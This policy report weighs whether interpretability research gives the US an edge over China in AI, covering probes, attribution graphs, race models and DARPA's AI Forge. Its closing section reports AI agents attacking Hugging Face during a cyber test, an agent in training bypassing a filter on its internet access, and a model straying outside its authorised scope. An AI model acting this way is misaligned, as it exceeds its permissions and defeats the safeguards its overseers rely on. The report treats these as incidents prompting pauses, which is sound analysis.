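# Whether interpretability research confers strategic advantage in AI competition

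## What it means to explain an AI model, and what would count as an advantage

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour, chiefly by examining the computations inside it. It has recently become part of the debate about AI competition. Firms in the United States and China are racing to build the most capable models, and their governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Some people in the field think that whoever understands these models best will gain an advantage, and some governments have begun to fund the research. Others think the advantage is slight, or that a country already ahead should use its lead to give researchers more time to understand the models. Judging between these views requires being clear about what it means to understand a model and what counts as an advantage.

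The companies that sell large language models cannot fully explain how the models work. A food-delivery app has a tip button because a programmer put one there, but nobody writes the rules of a large language model in that way. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs are good. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Developers have still improved the models quickly and sold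 them, which is a reason to doubt that understanding and competitive success go together.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every parameter of a model exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any internal value. No biologist has that sort of access to a cell. But researchers lack a description at a level that would let a person predict and control what the whole system does.

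### Three kinds of understanding

Developers can understand some things about a model without examining its internals. They know that performance improves fairly regularly as they use more computing power (compute) for training, and they plan around it. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022, for instance, relate a model's size to the amount of training data that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

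Regularities like these support forecasts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, and that on past trends this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. This helps someone decide how many chips to buy, but it doesn't explain why a model refused one request and granted another.

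Another kind of understanding concerns what a model represents internally. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. Researchers first looked for concepts in single artificial neurons, and they found some in image models, including a neuron that detects cars. Most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Amodei's examples of features found by Anthropic's researchers include one for "genres of music that express discontent".

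Researchers can also use features to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by strengthening or weakening an internal pattern while it runs. When Anthropic's team strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for can use a probe, a simple classifier that detects one property, such as harmful intent, from the model's internal activity. They gather examples with and without the property, record the model's activations for each, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, so a probe may pick up information that the model carries but never uses.

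Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, therefore set stricter conditions before a pattern h(x), the activity that an input x produces, counts as representing a property Z:

- The pattern must carry information about Z. Formally, the mutual information I(h(x); Z) must be high enough for someone to train a successful probe.
- The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the task.
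- Misrepresentation must be possible. If researchers patch in the pattern from an input that has the property, the model should become more likely to mistake an input without it for one that has it.

Features are only the parts of a model, and a mechanism is how those parts produce an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer the parts of a trained network and how they interact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) provides the usual example, from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model made by Anthropic. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model supplies "Austin". It might have memorised the pairing of Dallas and Austin, or it might work out the answer in two steps. The researchers drew an attribution graph, which maps the intermediate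 steps between a single prompt and the response. In the graph, the feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin.

### What makes an explanation scientific

A diagram like this could still be plausible but wrong, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the model. They swapped the Texas features for California ones and left the prompt unchanged. If the model reaches its answer through Texas, the swap should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. There would be no reason to expect this result if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

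An explanation is scientific if it predicts what will happen when someone changes the model or its input, and if that prediction could have been wrong. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. In their account, researchers reverse engineer a network by breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. When a test fails, the researchers have to revise the hypotheses or divide the network differently.

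An explanation must do more than match the model's answers, because two systems can reach the same answers by different methods. One small model trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. An explanation based on ordinary adding and carrying would have got every sum right but misdescribed how the model computed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the values the explanation gives at each layer also closely match the model's activations there. They define the match over a stated range of inputs, and an explanation that matched the outputs by luck may fail outside that range.

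How close the match has to be depends on what the explanation is for. A rough match is often enough for monitoring or steering a model. Assurance, meaning evidence sufficient to justify relying on a system for a stated use, may require a much closer match, particularly if the use is safety-critical. Whether a developer "understands" a model therefore depends on the use, and anyone who claims that understanding has strategic value has to name that use. Researchers have so far explained only a small part of any large model, at any level of precision.

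Evaluation, by contrast, measures a model by giving it tasks and observing its outputs, without looking inside. Capability evaluations typically test a complete system, including the prompts and software tools around the model, whereas mechanistic work isolates the network. For many purposes the complete system is the right thing to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that an account of one network may miss what happens when several models work together or when one relies heavily on outside tools. Evaluation is weak when it is unclear whether a model's outward behaviour can be trusted. Amodei writes that developers do look for deception by interacting with their models, but he likens this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

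A developer also cannot learn a model's reasons just by reading what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text is itself an output and may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. For example, a model could write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" after retrieving Austin directly from memory. The text would look the same if the model had first identified Texas and then its capital, so only an experiment on the model's internals could show which happened.

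### What would count as an advantage

A strategic advantage is a lasting ability to get results that a rival cannot match in time to affect the contest. For a firm, the results that matter are customers, cost and speed. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations of decisions, and he urged competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more in it themselves. Customers also choose models for other reasons. Chan (2026) gives the example of Airbnb in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Airbnb's chief executive described Qwen as fast, capable and inexpensive.

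For a state, the stakes are military, economic and diplomatic. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) treat AI as an emerging instrument of national power. They compare it with combat aircraft, where a small fifth-generation fleet would fare well against a larger second-generation one. Their proposed measures of national power in AI count a country's total compute and its frontier models in each generation. The levers they recommend include chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. The measures do not include how well a country understands its own models. Perhaps they should, or perhaps Clancy and Naugle are right to think that power can be measured without it.

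People also describe the contest differently. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are running several races at once, in efficient models, adoption, robots and other physical uses, and domestic chipmaking, rather than chiefly pursuing artificial general intelligence. A lead (the time a rival would need to match the front-runner's present capability) can be long in one race and worth little in another. There is also no agreement on how long a lead should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

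The sections below apply three tests, devised for this report, to decide whether understanding an AI model confers an advantage.

1. Understanding must have a useful effect that rivals cannot get another way. Suppose one firm blocks dangerous requests with a probe and a competitor blocks just as many with an ordinary filter on the text. The probe may be good engineering, but it brings no edge.
2. It must arrive in time. The obstacle here is the understanding lag, the distance between what models can do and what their developers can explain about them. An explanation of last year's model helps in this year's contest only as far as it carries over.
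3. It must be hard to copy. Knowledge is excludable when its holder can keep others from using it. A method that anyone can read about and apply is not excludable. A method that works only with access to a closed model's parameters might be.

Research that fails all three can still be worth doing for the sake of safety. It just does not put anybody ahead.

### The contest in late 2026

According to Epoch AI, every frontier AI model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In November, Anthropic released one new model under two names: Fable 5.2, which has safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which is available to approved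 organisations in cybersecurity and biomedicine (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Later that month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and warned that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

American AI companies have far more resources than Chinese ones. Chan told Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, while Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion across three years. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

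Estimates of the gap differ. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's figure because American labs often hold their best models back before release. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the difference in performance had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

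Many of the models Chinese labs produce are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and inspect their parameters. On May 29, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That lag equals 8 points on its index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

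The newer figures cover a narrower range of tasks, and most are larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that compares public benchmarks with private ones, suggests that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show. Four months therefore looks like the low end of the range.

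AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities spread without the same safeguards. The interval also matters for interpretability, because a university group or a rival government can already study the internals of a model that is only some months behind the best, without anyone's permission.

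## The view that understanding brings leadership

Some researchers think that leadership in AI will pass from the companies that train the largest models to those that can explain them. Bau, McGrath and colleagues make the boldest case for this view in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025). They wrote it that March, while the US government was drafting its AI Action Plan, and invited officials to reuse the text. Similar arguments soon appeared in congressional testimony, a think-tank memo and Amodei's essay. The government now runs a research programme based partly on the same reasoning.

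### The argument and its authors

Bau and colleagues begin by arguing that because models are opaque, developers cannot predict where a model will fail. Companies therefore cannot build many of the ambitious applications they have in mind, and the systems they do deploy make unexpected errors. The paper names no particular application, but Amodei gives examples in his essay. He writes that people don't use AI models in many high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings because a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage assessment, he adds, the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, which rules out opaque models.

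Bau and colleagues' next premise is that the most valuable thing about AI will be knowledge that people do not yet have. They think some systems already contain such knowledge, citing AlphaFold and Evo 2, which predict parts of biological systems better than people ever could, and AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. Nobody can plan for this knowledge or write a test for it in advance, because the person writing the test would need to know the answer. It might be a clever way to solve a problem or a new way to deceive the user.

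Bau and colleagues argue that people get this knowledge by inspecting AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that people facing a superhuman AI will be like three-year-olds. Bau and colleagues reply that even people who could never outwit such a system can still study its internal calculations. They point to researchers who extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to leading chess grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. Other researchers extracted tens of thousands of features from Evo 2, which scientists are now analysing for new insights into genomes.

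Bau and colleagues conclude that the most important progress in AI will shift from training models to interpreting them, and that whoever interprets them best will dominate. They expect interpretability to take years more innovation than training, so they want the United States to support start-ups and outside researchers instead of relying on today's leading developers. Most of those developers sell access to a model and keep its internals closed, which Bau and colleagues consider a national weakness.

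Bau and colleagues' remedy is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research facility that lets outsiders study a model without copying it. Researchers send analysis code to run on the computers that hold the model. The model's owner can monitor what the code does and limit how much data leaves. They ask the government for sustained funding for NDIF and similar projects, a working group on interpretability and control standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and computing resources set aside for interpretability research.

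Three of the four have a stake in the answer, and the paper lists their positions. David Bau directs NDIF, which the first recommendation would fund by name. Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a start-up that develops and applies interpretability techniques, and is its chief scientist. Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that audits AI systems under contract to developers and governments. The fourth, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, lists no comparable interest. The first three would not lose if the government spent too much on interpretability, though that does not make the argument wrong.

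Some of these premises are stronger than others. Opacity rules out some uses of AI, but plainly not the whole market. The claim that people must inspect a model to use its knowledge is too strong. A biologist can check a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold in the laboratory without knowing how the network arrived at it. Inspection helps when people want a general principle to apply elsewhere, as the chess players did, or when nobody can check the answer. People can also have access to a model's calculations without being able to explain them, as is already the case with open-weight models.

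The last step, from understanding to dominance, has the biggest gap. NDIF would let many researchers study the same models, and they would presumably publish their findings, which rivals could also read. Bau and colleagues complain that closed American models have pushed researchers towards R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and say this has put Chinese AI in the lead in the latest interpretability work. But an American laboratory that studies R1 learns as much as a Chinese one does. If openness helps a country, it must be because that country has more people and companies able to use the results. That could be a real advantage, but it comes from the researchers and start-ups around the models rather than from secret knowledge of how they work.

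### Biochemistry, AOL and the steam engine

Bau and colleagues rest much of their case on two comparisons, and the stronger one is with medicine. They write that the dominant companies in biology understand genes and chemistry in detail, so they do not breed new species blindly or guess at new medicines. For example, in 1978 scientists at the American company Genentech and their collaborators made human insulin by inserting the right genes into bacteria, which they could not have done without knowing how cells read DNA.

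Many drugs also worked long before anyone could explain how. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899 and profited from it for decades before the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main action in 1971. Understanding also rarely protects a drug company from competitors, because the biochemistry is in textbooks. Companies usually rely on a patent on the molecule to keep rivals out.

The other comparison is with AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of people around 2000 and then collapsed. Bau and colleagues say AOL lost because it thought controlling access was the key to the internet, while the winners, including Google and Amazon, made the web "interpretable to people". The researchers think OpenAI and its peers are making the same mistake as AOL.

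This comparison depends on a change in the meaning of "interpretable". Google helped people find web pages. It did not explain how the internet works, and it keeps much of its own ranking method secret. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that builds a useful product on another company's model, as Airbnb did with Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive praised Qwen for qualities other than transparency. AOL's fall does suggest that a company selling access can lose to companies that build on an open system, which is an argument for letting outsiders build. So far, though, the closed American developers still make the most capable models and earn far more than their Chinese rivals.

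The history of the steam engine is evidence against this view. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of British mines by 1712, and James Watt patented his much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how such engines turn heat into work in 1824, and physicists set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then Britain had led the world in steam power for more than a century through skilled trial and error, careful measurement and partial theories. Carnot was French, but his theory did not give France the lead. The theory did prove useful later, when Rudolf Diesel based the design of his engine on thermodynamics in the 1890s.

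Synthetic dyes support Bau and colleagues' argument better than either precedent they chose. William Perkin, a British student, discovered a purple dye by accident in 1856, and Britain took an early lead in the new industry. German chemists then worked out the structure of the dye molecules, and German firms hired many chemists to design new dyes. By 1914 those firms made most of the world's supply. British manufacturers could read the same chemistry journals, but Germany had far more trained chemists, and its firms had built laboratories to employ them. Understanding the chemistry helped Germany overtake Britain, though patent law and business organisation also contributed.

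The steam engine and the dyes suggest that an industry can advance a long way by trial and error while each round still brings improvement. Explanation starts to decide who leads when there are too many possibilities to try, as with dyes, or when people want a product they would never find by chance, such as bacteria that make insulin. AI developers do not seem to have reached that point with general capability, since the best score on Epoch AI's index is still rising steadily. They may have reached it in uses where a customer needs to know why a model made a decision.

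### Proposals to Washington

A month after Bau and colleagues wrote, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, presented a more modest version of the argument to Congress (Fist, 2025). At an April 8 House hearing about DeepSeek, he said that AI capabilities had advanced greatly without equivalent advances in interpretability, robustness and security, because private companies concentrate on commercial applications. He argued that customers around the world would be more likely to choose American models if those models were more reliable than foreign ones.

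Fist proposed a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project to explain systematically how today's models process information. He thought the defence budget could help pay for it, since the armed forces want reliable models and an understanding of what an adversary's systems can do. Interpretability might also let them detect a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a model to appear only under certain conditions. To find new methods, the government could offer prizes or make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a solution if someone produces one that meets set criteria. The United States used such tools in Operation Warp Speed, its COVID vaccine programme.

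The Human Genome Project released its data for anyone to use, and scientists in every country benefited. A similar map of AI models would help American developers, but it would also help their rivals unless the government kept it secret. Fist does not discuss this problem with the genome comparison. It matters less for Fist's point about adversaries, because an intelligence agency that can find a backdoor in a foreign model gains from the discovery even if other people know the general technique.

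*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its policy fellows, bases its case for interpretability on adoption. It cites a warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body that reported in 2021, that if AI systems are unreliable or unpredictable, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The memo also argues that if AI reaches human level before anyone can explain it, the United States will have to either deploy powerful systems it does not understand or hold back and risk falling behind.

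The memo describes three practical benefits that better understanding might bring. Developers could correct an outdated fact inside a model, or remove a memorised secret, without making the model worse at other things, as present methods tend to do. They might also learn why models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The research has not produced these benefits so far, and the memo acknowledges that some experts are sceptical.

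It makes three recommendations:

- The government should fund basic interpretability research and name it a "strategic priority" in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan when they ask Congress for money.
- Federal agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Together they would attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use, find the weaknesses and use interpretability to fix them.
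- Agencies should prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

The procurement proposal would do the most to create a competitive advantage, because it would give companies a direct financial reason to explain their models. It is also the hardest to carry out, because agencies would need a way to rank models by how well people understand them, and the memo concedes that defining one is currently difficult. A company could publish extensive interpretability research and still be unable to explain the model it was selling.

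Amodei made the business version of the argument in April 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability. He said the company was expanding its own research, investing in interpretability start-ups and aiming for methods that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also thanked McGrath, who wrote the March paper with three others, for comments on a draft, so the two documents are not wholly independent.

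Amodei urged competitors to invest in interpretability too, and he wanted companies to disclose how they used it to test models so that they could learn from one another. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind took this advice, Anthropic's edge would shrink, and he would count that as a success. His claim is best read as a bet that Anthropic would benefit from starting early. His statement of intent is not evidence that Anthropic's products have gained from an early start.

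### How the US government took up the view

The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a technology programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Control means making sure systems do what their operators intend, and adversarial robustness means withstanding deliberate attack. The plan called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, to lead the programme in collaboration with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

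The result is AI Forge, which the agencies announced on June 1, 2026. Its roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge*, describes a gap between what AI companies build and what national security requires. Military systems may have to act in life-or-death situations, faster than people can supervise them, and still meet strict certification standards. Private industry does not focus on these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff, so the work remains "underfunded and under-explored". AI Forge pays universities to do the early research and gives them access to frontier models and computing power. DARPA hopes this will lower the risk enough for companies to invest later.

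The roadmap sets five challenges under the heading of interpretability:

- Researchers should find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. DARPA notes that many current methods show only a correlation.
- When a system fails after a long series of interactions, investigators should be able to trace the root cause without access to the model's internals.
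- Automated tools should produce explanations at scale, since experts cannot write each one by hand. Something must also check these tools continuously, because an automated explanation can be fluent and false.
- For AI agents, which plan, use tools and update their own memory, operators should be able to learn why the system took a whole sequence of actions and not just why a model produced one word.
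- Scientists should have ways to verify discoveries made by AI systems that surpass human experts, including in cases where there is no known answer to compare them with.

DARPA uses "interpretability" broadly. The work on long failures explicitly excludes looking inside the model, and the work on scientific discovery is mostly about evaluation. The challenge on causes is closest to what Bau and colleagues had in mind, and it lists extracting new concepts from models trained on scientific data as a secondary use.

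The claim that industry underfunds this research is plausible, but the roadmap gives no spending figures to support it. Eight frontier AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that agreed on the challenges, and they stand to benefit. On its *AI Forge* page, DARPA tells such companies that the programme lets them draw on the country's best university researchers. The claim is also in tension with Amodei's, because companies would have good reason to pay for interpretability themselves if it brought a clear commercial advantage. Both claims could still be true, because a bank and an army need different things from an explanation. But the government's case for public funding depends on the commercial reward being weak or distant, at least for military problems.

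AI Forge also rests on a narrower view of advantage than that of Bau and colleagues. DARPA hypothesises in its *AI Forge* (2026) announcement that "pre-competitive" research, which companies can share before they compete on products, will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The rules for taking part fit this aim. GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, states in *About AI Forge* that only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project and that foreign participants need approval, but that teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences. Because rivals could then use the results too, any American advantage would have to come from putting them to use first.

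The programme is small and has just begun. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter to universities from Matthew Marge (2026), who manages AI Forge at DARPA, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. GovSignals reports that the opening round capped budgets at $1.5 million per project, excluding computing costs, and allowed each university to submit one proposal on one challenge.

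By late August, GovSignals' *AI Forge* listed the opening round as closed and showed 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published results. DARPA's programme page still listed no awards in late October. GovSignals expects new calls for proposals about every six months. DARPA plans to revise the challenges on the same schedule, so the first revision would come in about December 2026.

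In October the Pentagon described AI Forge as a $40 million initiative, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission*. That would pay for about 26 projects at $1.5 million each, spread across interpretability, control and robustness. The Human Genome Project, which Fist took as his model, cost roughly $3 billion.

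## The view that a lead should be spent on gaining understanding

Bau and colleagues expect understanding to bring leadership. Others argue that a country should first get ahead, through better chips and models, and then give up part of its lead so that researchers have time to work out how the models behave. Amodei holds both this view and the commercial one, although they have different implications for sharing research. A company whose advantage came from understanding would want to keep its findings secret, but Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, including its interpretability work. On this view, the advantage comes from chips, and a rival that understands its own models is less dangerous to everyone.

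### Amodei's security buffer

Amodei made the case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he called the extra time a "security buffer". The argument runs as follows:

1. Very powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. It would matter so much to the economy and national security that he thinks it unacceptable for people not to know how it works.
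2. Interpretability may not be ready by then, but it is improving quickly. A year before he wrote, nobody could trace a language model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it. One or two more years could therefore make a large difference.
3. If the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, neither will dare to slow down. Amodei expects a tie of this kind unless the United States restricts chip exports.
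4. Well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years.
5. The democracies could then "spend" part of that lead on interpretability and still build the most powerful systems first.

He said in the ChinaTalk interview that if the United States were two years ahead, for example, it might spend six months of that time making sure its own systems were safe. He added that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He therefore favours export controls, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

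The timing is tight even on his own figures. In the essay he bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years. Even if it takes only five, it would arrive in 2030, and a two-year delay starting in 2027 would end in 2029.

Amodei also doubted that anyone would slow down, even among companies in democratic countries. In a footnote he compared resisting the market for AI to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought that only compelling evidence of danger could make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence. The argument is partly circular, because companies would need some understanding before agreeing to the delay that was supposed to provide it.

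### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes how the United States might build such a lead. In its first scenario, the government tightens export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, the government does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains ground by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling it cheaply abroad.

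The difference between the scenarios comes mostly from chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese labs make up part of the shortfall with smuggled chips and chips rented in foreign data centres. They also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says they do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It thinks closing these routes may make it possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

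Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends, and its projected lead is well above the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The projection is best treated as a target, and reaching it would also require that Chinese labs find no new way around the restrictions.

The paper suggests that democracies could use a long lead to set the rules for AI, strengthen their cyber defences and negotiate with Beijing from a better position. It also argues that close competition pushes companies to release models without prudent safety measures. But it does not propose slowing down to study the models. In its favourable scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, so the United States is not spending it. A year after Amodei described the buffer, his company had a detailed plan for building one but no comparable plan for using it.

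### What race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between safety and speed, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

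A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. Teams do not care who wins safely when e is 0, but they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the second team can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The second team will let the leader win as long as

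s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a precaution level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or full precautions if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.5 reduces that chance to zero. If the lead stays at 0.25 and enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent.

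This supports Amodei's basic idea that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. It also shows that hostility makes a lead less useful, which matters if the measures that widen the lead also make the rival more hostile. *Racing to the precipice* finds that additional teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports the surprising result that the danger increases as the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

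*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies that last result. It models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, each choosing how much safety to give up for performance. Its main addition is decisiveness, meaning how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. The slightest lead guarantees victory in the 2013 model, but this paper lets the chance rise more gradually. It finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

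Information has two opposite effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply in order to win. Sharing information makes the race safer overall unless it is highly decisive. Political leaders tend to describe AI as exactly that kind of race. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said in September, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

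Both models assume that precautions slow a team down and that taking more of them makes the technology safer. Interpretability research might not fit either assumption, since a method that also improved the AI system would slow its developer less, and months of research might produce nothing useful. The 2013 model also holds each team's capability fixed, so a rival cannot catch up while the leader takes precautions.

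### How long a pause a lead can cover

A rival's ability to catch up matters a great deal when the lead is only months long. If a developer with a lead of L months stops improving its models for P months while its rival works at the usual pace, the rival closes P months of the gap through its own work and C months by copying. The leader stays ahead only if P + C is less than L.

Nobody knows the right value for C, so this example assumes that copying gives the rival one extra month of progress for every three months of the pause. Once the rival catches up, it has nothing left to copy and moves ahead at its normal pace. The table gives the position at the end of the pause.

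| Length of pause | 4-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Level | Leader 8 months ahead | Leader 20 months ahead |
| 6 months | Rival 3 months ahead | Leader 4 months ahead | Leader 16 months ahead |
| 12 months | Rival 9 months ahead | Rival 3 months ahead | Leader 8 months ahead |
| 18 months | Rival 15 months ahead | Rival 9 months ahead | Level |

In Amodei's example, a leader with a two-year lead can comfortably spend six months of it. A leader four months ahead would lose the race by spending the same six months, and four months is about how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. With the average American lead of seven months, a leader could pause for a little over five months. That estimate may be slightly too low, because the measured gap already reflects the copying that Chinese labs do now. With no extra copying, the limit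 would be seven months.

Slowing down also uses up a lead. A developer that works at half speed for two years ends up a year behind where it would have been, just as if it had stopped for one year, and its rival has had twice as long to copy it.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself on dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists this change among his complaints about Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October post on his newsletter.

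The new condition follows the logic of the security buffer, since a company that is barely ahead has little time to spare. But it also shows a problem with the argument, which is that a national lead over China does not give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI, its nearest competitor. Even if the United States were two years ahead, each of its companies could still be afraid to stop.

The companies did pause parts of their work later in the year, after their AI agents got out of control. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and according to its *Path to Astra*, it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, said the company had halted external cyber evaluations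 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. The company ended that training run and paused all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

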